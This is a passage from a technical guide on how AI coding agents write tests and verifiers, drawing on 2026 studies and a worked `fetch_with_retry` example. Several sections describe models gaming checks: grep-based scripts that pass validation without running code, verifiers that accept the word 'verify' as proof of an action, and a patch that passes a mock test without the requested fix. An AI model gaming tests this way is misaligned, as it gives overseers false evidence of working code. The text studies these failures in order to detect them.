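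The valid alternatives are programs made to violate neighbouring requirements. If a program breaks only requirement 2, it still satisfies requirement 1, so checks written for requirement 1 should accept it. Every task has at least one such program. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 tasks by hand and confirmed the automatic decisions on 98% of them.

Checks count as faithful if they reject the violating implementation and accept both the correct code and every valid alternative. The table's third column combines the two kinds of false rejection.

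| Agent | Rejects the violation | Rejects a program that meets the requirement | Faithful | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | $0.74 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | $1.79 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | $0.43 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | $1.48 |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught the violation on about 8% more of the tasks than GLM-5.3, but it also wrongly rejected programs on about 8% more, so the two tied. A benchmark that counted only caught violations would have put GPT-5.6 Sol clearly ahead.

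Better inputs would solve only part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues reran the checks that had missed a violation on inputs known to expose it. The checks then caught about two-thirds of the missed violations for GPT-5.6 Sol and half for GLM-5.3, but only about a quarter for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The remaining checks still passed, even though the inputs triggered the wrong behaviour.

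The false rejections are harder to interpret. Each valid alternative in this benchmark breaks another requirement of the same feature, so a suite for the whole feature should reject it anyway, and a team that runs all its tests together would lose little from these mistakes. But the agent's task contained only one requirement, so if its checks depended on neighbouring behaviour, it had probably taken that behaviour from the code. The alternatives are also close copies of the reference and probably differ from it less than candidate B differs from A, so checks that accepted them might still reject a substantially different design.

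### When the reference is wrong

Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks with the violating implementation as the reference. Each cell gives the result with a correct reference, followed by the result with a violating one.

| Model | Rejects the violation | Rejects the correct code | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
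| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. The middle column avoids the problem with the valid alternatives, because the correct code meets every requirement of the feature and rejecting it is always a mistake.

The agents sometimes found that their own checks rejected the reference, which meant that either the checks or the code was wrong. Each agent attributed nearly all of its conflicts to the same cause. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 treated their checks as wrong, so they often accepted the faulty code, and their detection rates fell sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the code as wrong. They still detected the violation about as often as before, but their checks included conditions that weren't in the requirement, and so rejected the correct code much more often.

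Suppose candidate C is the reference for `fetch_with_retry`, and it makes four calls where the agent's test allows three. If the agent assumes its test is wrong, it changes the 3 to a 4. If it assumes the code is wrong, it keeps the 3, but it might still copy something else that C happens to do, such as making one call when `attempts` is 0. Its suite would then reject candidate A over a case that the criteria exclude.

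In the 2024 experiments, copying may have been due to missing requirements, older models or crude filters. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents an exact requirement and told them to put it above the code, but the agents still wrote much worse checks when the code was wrong. A team checking an agent's work doesn't yet know whether the code is correct, so it can't tell whether it is getting the worse checks.

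### Hiding the code

A test writer that can't see the implementation can't copy it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how well agents do without seeing it, by having them write complete suites for 165 command-line programs from specifications that were typically more than 5,000 words long. A command-line program's specification already includes its commands and their output, so the writer needs no separate list of signatures.

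Most of the tests were valid. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the six models, and 96% of its tests passed on the real program, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the mutants. The other models' suites caught between 19% and 50%. For example, one specification allows a search command to take several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault.

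Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the finished program, but not read its source code, while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Seeing the right answers helped the model correct a few wrong expectations but didn't lead it to choose more revealing inputs.

Test quality fell much further when the specification was worse. For 30 of the programs, Egashira and colleagues replaced their specification with the developers' documentation, and the share of mutants caught by GPT-5.6 Sol's tests fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. They had derived the original specifications from existing tests and refined them until agents could build the programs from them. Few teams write specifications that thorough, so the results for hidden code are probably better than most teams would get.

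The source of the requirement also matters. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten real Java bugs in which models wrote expected results from a business requirement without seeing any code. The results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. But Ma had written the requirements by comparing the buggy code with its repair, which a team doesn't have when it writes its criteria. The opposite problem arises when someone writes the requirement by reading the faulty code. Liang and colleagues point out that a docstring generated from buggy code is still derived from that code, even if the test writer sees nothing else.

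### How much of the repository to show

Tests for large projects need databases, services and objects in particular states, and a requirement rarely explains how to create them. In *Req2Test-Bench*, a benchmark of Gherkin scenarios, Qi and colleagues compared two levels of hiding code from the test writer. In the target-hidden version, placeholders replace the code that implements the behaviour under test, and the writer can read the rest of the project. In the all-hidden version, placeholders replace all the production code. Both versions keep the function declarations, shared fixtures and test data, and both remove the developers' code for every scenario.

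The table gives results for the five configurations that ran with high reasoning effort, in order of cost. As before, an adequate test catches every mutant that the developers' own test catches. Each cell shows the target-hidden figure first, then the all-hidden figure.

| Agent and model | Cost per test | Passing | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | $0.04 | 66.2% / 57.1% | 28.3% / 27.8% |
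| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.16 | 80.5% / 73.7% | 34.4% / 30.7% |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.24 | 82.8% / 75.4% | 33.8% / 33.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.68 | 80.9% / 78.4% | 35.9% / 34.8% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | $1.16 | 73.5% / 65.3% | 31.3% / 29.1% |

Hiding the surrounding code reduced the share of passing tests by 2.5 to 9.1 points, but reduced the share of adequate tests by at most 3.7 points. So the surrounding code mainly helps the writer produce a test that runs. Without it, more tests broke rules that a declaration doesn't reveal, for example by calling an operation that a class doesn't support. Even with signatures, GPT-6 Luna called a function that doesn't exist in 40 of its tests for PrestaShop, an online shop system.

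The gap between passing and adequate tests is much larger than the effect of hiding the target. Even if a test needs to catch only 95% of the developers' mutants, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeds on 53.9% of the target-hidden scenarios. Most of the inadequate tests ran a line containing a fault that they missed, so the writer usually reached the right code but checked too little.

Using more expensive models helped little for the added cost. Within Codex, switching from GPT-6 Luna to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash multiplied the cost by six and raised the share of adequate tests by 5.5 points. Switching from there to GPT-6 Sol multiplied the cost by nearly five again, with no measurable gain.

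As described earlier, nearly all the inadequate tests that Qi and colleagues examined fell short where the scenario didn't state the setup or the expected outcome. In 120 of those 200 tests, the missing information was in files the agent could have read, such as fixtures and helpers, so access to the repository wasn't enough by itself. When they added a paragraph to the prompt telling the agent to set up each scenario with the project's own fixtures, helpers and entry points, the share of adequate tests rose by 6 to 15 points across three models.

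For most of the other 80 tests, the missing convention appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed. A real team can leave its existing tests in place. An experiment suggests that this would help. It used 100 requirements for which GPT-6 Luna had failed to write a passing test. The model succeeded for 39 of them when it simply tried again, and for 74 when it could also see its own earlier tests of simpler, related scenarios.

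On this evidence, the best starting point is the repository with the target code removed, plus the relevant signatures and the existing tests. The simplest way to do this is to write the new tests before the coding agent starts, when the target code doesn't exist yet. If the task is to change an existing function, the old version will still be there, and the prompt should specify which of its behaviours must stay the same.

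### A separate test writer

Hiding the code works only if the test writer isn't also the implementer. A model that has just written candidate C still has its interpretation of `attempts` in the conversation, even if it doesn't reopen the file. Even an implementer that understands the requirement perfectly can test only the cases it had already thought of.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured how much it helps to separate the test writer from the builder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small Python services five times, writing its own tests each time. Other writers then produced tests in fresh conversations. Sion and April compared the suites on 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault.

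| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, sample tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| The same model, fresh conversation | Specification and class name | 90.6% |
| The same model, fresh conversation | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| The same model, fresh conversation | Specification first, then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh conversation | Specification first, then the code | 85.1% |

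The builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, so this experiment couldn't show a test writer copying a bug from the code into the tests. That may be why the writers who saw the code did so well here. They also received mutants that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them.

The experiment does show that builders leave gaps in their tests. In one service, a user who repeats a payment request must not pay twice, even after logging in again. The builder implemented this correctly by tying the request's identifier to the user, but never tested that it wasn't tied to the login session. Sion and April had two faults of this type. The builder's tests caught neither in any run, while the test writer that read the specification first and then the code caught them in 6 of 10 cases. That writer's overall advantage is modest, though, because it and the builder did equally well on 34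 of the 46 faults.

Starting from the specification also helped test writers notice ambiguities in it. Sion and April had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty payment identifier is valid. The same-model writers that began without the code raised this point in 8 of 10 runs. The builder and the writer that had the code from the start never raised it, perhaps because the code already contained an answer.

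These results support a fixed order. The test writer works from the requirement, and someone then freezes the tests. Only after that, the writer may read the code and add tests, but may not change the expected results of the existing ones. In Sion and April's study, this order caught the most faults but also led to false rejections. Only 0.7% of the resulting tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to reject a candidate. After the researchers corrected a defect in their test runner, the suites still rejected the correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

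Separation doesn't help when both models misread the requirement in the same way. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested how often this happens between implementers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had coding agents write 48 working programs from one specification, using five agent tools, models from several companies and three programming languages, and ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

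Many of the shared failures came from one condition about the smallest circle that contains three points. Several models used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Programs also got two other conditions wrong because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Ron and colleagues studied programs rather than tests, but a test writer has to compute the same circle to get its expected result. If it makes the same mistake, its suite will accept programs that share it and reject correct ones.

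Using a model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch more faults. In Sion and April's study, GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than a fresh copy of the builder's own model, although they compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may be the weaker tester. Egashira and colleagues combined the suites of three models from different companies and caught 59% of mutants, compared with 54% for the best model alone. Liang and colleagues observe that a checker with an independent source of information adds new evidence even if it runs on the same model.

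For `fetch_with_retry`, a small change of wording could cause a shared misreading. If criterion 2 said "It retries up to `attempts` times", one call followed by three retries would be a natural interpretation. An implementer could write candidate C on that basis, a separate test writer could independently expect four calls, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Neither model can tell from the sentence alone which reading the author intended, so the test writer should list the points it found unclear, and the author should settle them before anyone freezes the tests.

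## Tests that look for words instead of running the code

A test writer with a clear requirement and no access to the implementation can still produce a test that never runs the code. Here is one for `fetch_with_retry`:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def test_has_a_retry_loop():
    source = Path("fetcher.py").read_text()
    assert "except ConnectionError" in source
    assert "range(attempts" in source
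```

The test reads the file as text and accepts it if it contains two strings. It accepts candidate A, which is correct, but rejects B, which is also correct but has no loop. It also accepts all three wrong candidates. C makes one call too many, D suppresses the last error, and E has the strings only in a comment. Accepting one of the two correct candidates gives a TPR of 50, and accepting all three wrong ones gives a TNR of 0. The normalized balanced accuracy is therefore 50 + 0 − 100 = −50, while reversing every verdict would give 50.

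A keyword-level test like this one passes when certain strings, names or files are present, whether or not the code does what the requirement asks. Refining the search would raise the score, but only by making the test describe candidate A more closely. Ignoring comments would catch E and bring the score to −17. Also forbidding `attempts + 1` would catch C, and requiring the word `raise` would catch D, for a score of 50. B would still fail, and a new candidate that raised the error in the wrong place would pass.

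### Five kinds of keyword-level test

The most obvious tests of this kind search the source code. The four tests below all import the module, and three even call the function. They use `FakeCall` and `always_down` from the earlier test file. The last test assumes an extra criterion, that the function pauses for a second between attempts.

```python
from contextlib import suppress
from pathlib import Path
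from unittest.mock import patch

import fetcher

def test_module_is_in_place():
    assert Path("fetcher.py").exists()
    assert hasattr(fetcher, "fetch_with_retry")

def test_reports_the_failure(capsys):
    with suppress(ConnectionError):
        fetcher.fetch_with_retry(always_down())
    assert "failed" in capsys.readouterr().out

def test_returns_a_result():
    call = FakeCall("page")
    assert fetcher.fetch_with_retry(call) is not None

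def test_pauses_between_attempts():
    with patch("time.sleep") as sleep, suppress(ConnectionError):
        fetcher.fetch_with_retry(always_down())
    assert sleep.called
```

The `capsys` fixture captures printed text. `patch` replaces `time.sleep` with a mock, a stand-in object that records how the code uses it.

| What the test looks for | A wrong candidate it accepts | A correct candidate it rejects |
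|---|---|---|
| Strings in the source | E, which has them in a comment | B, which has no loop |
| A file and a function name | D, under the right name | A, saved as `fetcher/__init__.py` |
| A word in the output | D, with an added line that prints "failed" | A, which raises the error and prints nothing |
| Any result except `None` | C, which returns the page | A, if `call` correctly returns `None` |
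| A call to a mock | A version that pauses only before its first attempt | A version that pauses correctly but begins with `from time import sleep` |

Some of the rejections depend on details of Python. A module can be a single file or a folder containing `__init__.py`, and the same import line works for both. The line `from time import sleep` gives the module its own reference to the real function, so the patch doesn't affect that reference. The test for `None` accepts A and B when `call` returns a page, but it would reject both if `call` had nothing to return, for example after deleting a page.

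### Words in place of results

People write such tests too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) audited the official checking programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. One task requires a survival analysis, a statistical study of the time until some event. Its checker searches the analysis script for five patterns but never runs it. One line of code that never executes is enough to match all five. The checker passed a solution that used random numbers in place of the survival times.

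The same study includes a generated verifier that accepted words in a conversation as proof of an action. In this task, a customer asks a bank's AI agent about a fee rebate, and the agent has to verify the customer's identity, which leaves a record in the bank's database. The coding agent OpenCode, running the model GLM-5.2, wrote a verifier that accepted either of two things:

- a new verification record in the database, or
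- a conversation in which the agent used a word such as "verify" and the customer gave a detail such as a date of birth.

Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the step that logged the verification. The verifier still passed it because the conversation contained the right words. A verifier generated with their own system rejected the altered run. That system instructs the model to base the verdict on the database whenever the result can be seen there, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

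Word lists can also cause false rejections. In a retail task described by Yin and colleagues, a verifier written by GPT-6 Astra used a keyword list to recognise a customer's three office items. The list didn't include headphones, so the verifier counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a generated metric for travel plans that counts matches against fixed word lists. A jumble of the right words could score well on it. The study's alternative is a language model that judges the plan against written criteria, but this loses the repeatability of a test.

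A test that checks only the form of a result is stricter than `is not None`, but it can still pass code that doesn't work. One task in *Veritas* is to write a function that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The project comes with a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. OpenCode's verifier ran the function on signals from a healthy plate and checked that it returned one finite coordinate inside the plate within 120 seconds. The placeholder passed because a healthy plate has no damage to locate, so the verifier accepted any point inside it.

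The verifier from Zhang and colleagues' own system made up inputs with known answers. It chose three points on the plate, altered the signals that passed near each one to simulate damage, and required the function to locate each point to within 3 cm. All three points were 5.7 cm from the centre, so the placeholder failed on the first. The reference solution found all three.

A test can also run without checking anything. Qi and colleagues note that a Gherkin scenario may pass even if all its generated step definitions are empty, because a step fails only when its code raises an error.

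### The right event from the wrong operation

Even a mock that records a real event can mislead, if the event came from a different operation. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a case from Django, a Python web framework. Django's `OutputWrapper` passes a command's messages to an output stream. Streams often hold text back for a while, and flushing a stream makes it send the text on immediately. Calling `flush()` on the wrapper had no effect on the stream, and the task was to fix that. In outline, the official test did this:

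```python
sink = Mock()
out = OutputWrapper(sink)
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert sink.flush.called
```

The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left the wrapper's `flush()` unchanged and added a flush to `write()`. The test passed because the two writes flushed the stream and made `called` true. The explicit `out.flush()` still did nothing. Gao traced each recorded flush to the line that caused it, and none came from that call. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush()` itself and passed the same test, so a pass didn't show whether a model had made the right repair.

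Gao's follow-up test clears the mock's record just before the operation in question. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
out.write("Working...")
sink.flush.reset_mock()
out.flush()
assert sink.flush.called
```

Devstral's repair passes this test and Qwen's fails. The assertion's position immediately after the flush also matters. Gao found that correct repairs passed the original test even after the test's explicit `flush()` line was removed, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it. A later assertion could therefore pass because of this clean-up rather than the requested flush.

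Qwen's patch also broke writing to output objects that have a `write` method but no `flush`. This had worked before, but now it raised an exception. The official test missed this as well, because a mock accepts a call to any method.

This is one issue with one wrong patch, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the test in the earlier example has the same weakness. It would accept a function that pauses once before its first attempt, because `sleep.called` doesn't record when the pause happened. A better test would record the calls and pauses in one list and check their order.

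Gao also examined scripts in which agents checked their own repairs using stand-ins for parts of the project. Five of these scripts passed on both the original faulty code and the correct repair. One of the five imported the real Django and ran some of its database code, but a mock supplied the query results, so the code that orders them never ran. A test can therefore import the project, and even run some of it, without reaching the behaviour it is meant to check.

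### How common weak tests are

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public projects. They used text patterns to classify the assertions in the added lines. In 80.2% of the changes, those lines had no assertions or only weak ones. Weak assertions checked that a value exists, that something is true, that the code called a mock, or that the output matches a saved snapshot. The remaining changes compared values, checked errors, types or contents, or combined several of these.

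This result doesn't show that four out of five test files written by agents check nothing, because the method examines only the added lines. A small change to a file full of good assertions can count as having none. New files are a fairer measure, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex wrote 65% of them, so the overall figure mostly describes one agent that is now old.

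The classification also has some of the faults of a keyword-level test. `assert "range(attempts" in source` would presumably count as strong because it checks contents. For a function that reports leap years, `assert not is_leap_year(1900)` would presumably count as weak because it compares no values, even though it checks for the right answer. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that a strong label shows only that a test makes a comparison, not that the comparison checks the right property.

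It is also unclear whether people do much better. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared assertions in groups of only 20 test files each and didn't find a large gap, although its researchers had expected people's assertions to be clearly stronger than agents'. Their program failed to recognise 11.58% of the agents' assertion patterns, compared with 1.46% of people's. Some of these may have been calls to a project's own helper functions, which a search for familiar assertions would also miss.

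Reviewers didn't reliably stop weak tests. Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests had only weak assertions. They merged 59.7% of those that combined several kinds of strong assertion, but these pull requests were larger and went to more popular projects. After Banik and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the pull requests with the strongest assertions had 28% higher odds of being merged.

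These agents were not necessarily writing tests to verify someone else's work. The purpose of the change seemed to affect how often they wrote strong assertions, which appeared in 18.2% of test changes for new features, 24.9% for testing tasks and 25.6% for bug fixes.

### Why models write them

The best-documented reason for these tests is that a text search can pass the check used to validate them. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents turn GitHub pull requests into training tasks. For each task, an agent had to set up the project and write a script that failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. A script can meet this requirement without running the project by searching for a line that the repair added.

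Suppose that candidate C is the faulty version of `fetch_with_retry` and A is the repaired one. This command looks for a string in the file and succeeds if it finds a match:

```bash
grep -q "range(attempts):" fetcher.py
```

The command succeeds on A and fails on C, where the brackets contain `attempts + 1`, so it distinguishes those two versions. It also succeeds on D and E and fails on B.

Models do take this shortcut. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases. The figure fell to 77.8% when Chen and colleagues excluded scripts that a detector flagged for not really running the code. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.6% to 75.6%. So about 8% of Opus's apparently successful scripts and 12% of Sonnet's were shortcuts. Both models are well behind current ones, which may take the shortcut more or less often.

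*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives another reason, based on experience with tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Task writers often derive the test from their own solution instead of from the instruction. The test then checks for a specific library or depends so closely on one solution that it rejects any other correct approach. For example, a test writer could easily have copied the string `range(attempts` from candidate A. This is a practitioner's observation about task writers, not a measurement of models.

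Four other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from the conditions in which test writers work.

**The code won't build or import.** A text search needs no compiler, libraries or running database. In *SWE-Universe*, seven of the nine models had their lowest success rate on C and C++ projects, which are often hard to build, but Chen and colleagues don't break down the shortcuts by language. Agents can also run out of chances to run code. Yin and colleagues let theirs run code in the task environment only 20 times per task. At high reasoning effort in one setup, GPT-6 Astra hit this limit on 77 of 127 tasks. On 30 of the 32 tasks about customer service conversations, it hit the limit before it had written any of the verifier, so it had to write its checks without trying them.

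**The project is in another language.** Han and colleagues use pytest files to verify work in projects written in Go, Rust, C++ and other languages. A pytest file can't directly import a function from such a project, so it has to build the project, start a program and read the result. Reading the source as text takes only one line. In one group of tasks, the project's own JavaScript test tool wasn't available until the coding agent installed it.

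A configuration file or a page of documentation has no function to call, so searching it for a word is an obvious first way to test it. Han and colleagues ban such searches in their prompt, which suggests that they expected models to write them.

**The requirement doesn't name an interface.** A test writer who doesn't know a function's name can't call it, but can guess which words a solution will probably contain. *CodeMidas* (2026) addresses a related problem in its system for making coding tasks. An agent reviews each test and replaces assertions about a program's internal structure with checks of behaviour. The system rejects the task if an assertion depends on a private name and can't be replaced this way.

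### A detector for scripts that don't run the code

Chen and colleagues added their detector because comparing the faulty and repaired versions wasn't enough. The full procedure works like this:

1. A language model splits a pull request into changes to tests and changes to the code.
2. An agent applies the test changes, sets up the project and writes a script called `evaluation.sh`. It can run the existing tests or write new ones, and it can switch the project between its faulty and repaired versions.
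3. A language model reads the script and looks for signs of a shortcut, such as using `grep` on source files in place of a build or test command. If it finds one, the attempt fails immediately.
4. The system runs the script on both versions. The script must return a non-zero exit code on the faulty version and 0 on the repaired one.
5. If the script fails either check, the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns.

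The detector runs inside this loop, so an agent that writes a text search learns in time that it must try another approach. If the detector ran only at the end, the system would have to discard the whole attempt. Chen and colleagues used the procedure to build 807,693 tasks.

Chen and colleagues describe one script that the detector rejected. The task was to fix a bug in a Scala project, and the script used `grep` to look for particular code structures. They explain that a patch can contain the expected structures and still have logic errors. They accepted a script that ran a JavaScript project's existing tests, and another that ran new Python tests written by the model.

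The accepted Python script also shows the limits of the rule. It ran the faulty part of the program with mock objects and checked that no exception occurred, which is a reasonable test for a bug that causes a crash. But a script for `fetch_with_retry` that checked only for exceptions would accept candidate D, which is wrong because it fails to raise one. The detector checks whether a script runs the code, not whether it compares the result with anything. Chen and colleagues found that some tests in the finished collection didn't match their task descriptions.

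A language model can also misread a script. Automatic screening of the test code can catch some of the same patterns, such as a test that opens a source file, without using a model.

### When a text check is right

Some criteria are about text, and then a test should check the text. Suppose the function had this criterion: "If `attempts` is less than 1, it raises a `ValueError` with the message 'attempts must be at least 1'." The test has to compare the message:

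```python
def test_explains_a_bad_limit():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError) as caught:
        fetch_with_retry(FakeCall("page"), attempts=0)
    assert str(caught.value) == "attempts must be at least 1"
```

This test gets the message by running the function. A test that searched `fetcher.py` for the same sentence would pass a candidate that has it only in a comment, and would fail one that builds it from a constant. If the criterion required a `ValueError` but didn't specify a message, the test should check only the error's type. The tests in *CodeMidas* follow this rule.

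A test can also reasonably look for a library among the project's dependencies if the requirement names that library. In one group of tasks in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, agents were supposed to read a program's settings with Viper, a Go library. Without extra instructions, they used it in only 20 of 40 runs, and often wrote their own code to load the settings instead. A dependency check would catch a missing library, but other tests still have to check that the program uses it correctly, for instance that an environment variable overrides a value in the settings file.

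Without such a requirement, the same check is a mistake. Bercovich asks why a test should check that Pandas, a library for data analysis, is installed if the task never asked for it. Likewise, a task shouldn't tell an agent to edit a file with a particular text editor. Bercovich considers a restriction on method justified only if it prevents cheating. If an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, the tests should accept all of them, or the author should make the instruction more specific, which Bercovich usually finds simpler.

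*Good Benchmarks* also suggests that an instruction is specific enough if two experts could write separate verifiers from it and any solution that passes one would pass the other. By this standard, the string `range(attempts` doesn't belong in a test of `fetch_with_retry`, because a second expert would have no reason to require it. But a message quoted in the criterion would appear in both verifiers.

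Some criteria describe the source files themselves, so the direct way to check them is to read the files. One example is "Every Python file begins with the company's licence notice." Another is a rule that no password may appear in the repository, although a search for known passwords can show only that those particular ones are absent.

### Configuration files and documentation

A configuration file consists of text, but what matters is usually the value that a program gets from it. Suppose that `settings.toml` must set `attempts` to 5 in its `fetch` section. TOML is a common format for settings, and Python has a built-in parser for it, so both of these tests are short:

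```python
import tomllib
from pathlib import Path

def test_setting_by_text():
    assert "attempts = 5" in Path("settings.toml").read_text()

def test_setting_by_value():
    settings = tomllib.loads(Path("settings.toml").read_text())
    assert settings["fetch"]["attempts"] == 5
```

The text search accepts a file that sets `attempts = 50`, because that string begins with `attempts = 5`. It also accepts a file with the right setting in the wrong section or in a comment. It rejects `attempts=5`, which is the same setting without spaces. The second test gets all four cases right.

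A test that parses a file can also give the wrong result. GitHub's workflow files are written in YAML, another format for settings, and have a section called `on`. PyYAML, a widely used parser for Python, follows an older version of the YAML standard and reads an unquoted `on` as the value `True`. A test that looks up `workflow["on"]` would fail on a valid workflow file. The test writer can avoid this by loading the file with the software that will use it, or with a parser that follows the same rules.

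Parsing also can't show that the program uses the setting, because `fetcher.py` might ignore `settings.toml`. The strongest test starts the program with the file in place, gives it a server that never responds, and checks that it makes five calls. This takes more work and needs some way to connect the program to the fake server, so for a simple setting, a team might reasonably stop at checking the parsed value.

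The same approach works for parts of the documentation. If a criterion requires the README to show how to change the number of attempts, a search for the word "attempts" would accept an example that no longer works. If the README writes its examples as an interactive Python session, pytest can run them and compare the output with what the page shows:

```bash
pytest --doctest-glob="README.md"
```

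This command checks only the examples in the README. If there are none and the command runs no other tests, pytest exits with code 5. A person has to judge whether the surrounding explanation is clear, so the verifier should report that part of the criterion as unchecked.

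## Tests that reject correct work

Candidate B passes all seven checks in the suite for `fetch_with_retry`, but one more test could get it rejected. Suppose the author of candidate A had moved its comparison into a private helper, a function meant only for use inside the file:

```python
def _is_last(n, attempts):
    return n == attempts - 1
```

A test writer who has read that file may see a quick way to test criterion 4. If the helper always returns `True`, the function should re-raise the very first error:

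```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_reraises_on_the_last_attempt():
    call = always_down()
    with patch("fetcher._is_last", return_value=True):
        with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
            fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3)
    assert len(call.used) == 1
```

This test runs the code and checks what happens, so it isn't a keyword-level test. A passes, but B has no `_is_last`, so `patch` raises an `AttributeError` and the test fails before calling B's function. With this test added, the suite accepts A and rejects the other four candidates, which gives it a TPR of 50, a TNR of 100, and a normalized balanced accuracy of 50.

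A test is over-specified if it checks for something that isn't in the requirement, and so rejects some correct candidates. The helper test is over-specified, but it passes on the reference solution, A, so only a correct candidate with a different design can expose the problem. A test that expects four calls is simply wrong, because it contradicts criterion 2. It fails on A, so anyone who runs it there will notice the mistake.

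*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives a useful way to recognise such tests. It grades tests from 1 to 4 on whether they would pass every correct solution written by competent developers who know the project and have read the requirement, but have seen neither the tests nor the original solution. The strictest assertion decides the grade. The examples here are for `fetch_with_retry`.

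| Grade | What the test checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the requirement states | The function returns the first success |
| 2 | What a careful reader would infer | It retries after a `ConnectionResetError`, which is a kind of `ConnectionError` |
| 3 | One valid result among several | It returns `None` when `attempts` is 0 |
| 4 | How the author wrote the code | It uses a helper called `_is_last` |

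Grades 3 and 4 are over-specified. B fails the test in the third row too, because it makes one call when `attempts` is 0.

### People write them too

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced specific implementation details. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that doesn't use that name fails on the import. In another 18.8%, the tests required functionality that wasn't in the description. For example, one set of tests covers three faults that the original change fixed, but the description mentions only one of them. These shares are probably higher than in the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI chose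 problems that o3 often failed.

The tests in such benchmarks come from the pull request that solved the original problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, explains that developers write these tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution.

Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common over-specified tests are in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models rated it 3 or 4 for over-specification. Among tasks classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though human reviewers had screened them for this problem, and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

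A failed test doesn't show whether the patch or the test is at fault. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged test requirements in SWE-bench Verified, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the requested change. With the looser tests, 61% passed. One task was to restore the HTML attribute `maxlength` on a login form. The original test required the stored value to be the integer 255, so it rejected patches that stored the string "255", even though the resulting HTML was the same.

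Some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that passed only because the test was weakened. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the examples they inspected missed a case related to the reported one.

### What VerifierBench measured

A model that writes tests from a requirement has no pull request to copy from, but its tests can still require the details of one particular solution. *VerifierBench*, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, measures this on 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks for AI agents. For each task, an agent gets the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, but writes a verifier instead, which may be any program that returns PASS or FAIL. Some of these programs run a project's tests, but they aren't pytest files in general.

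Only 47 of the tasks are about code, all from SWE-bench Verified. Another 95 concern the tools an agent calls and the arguments it passes. The remaining 80 mostly depend on the final state of an environment, such as the orders in a shop's database.

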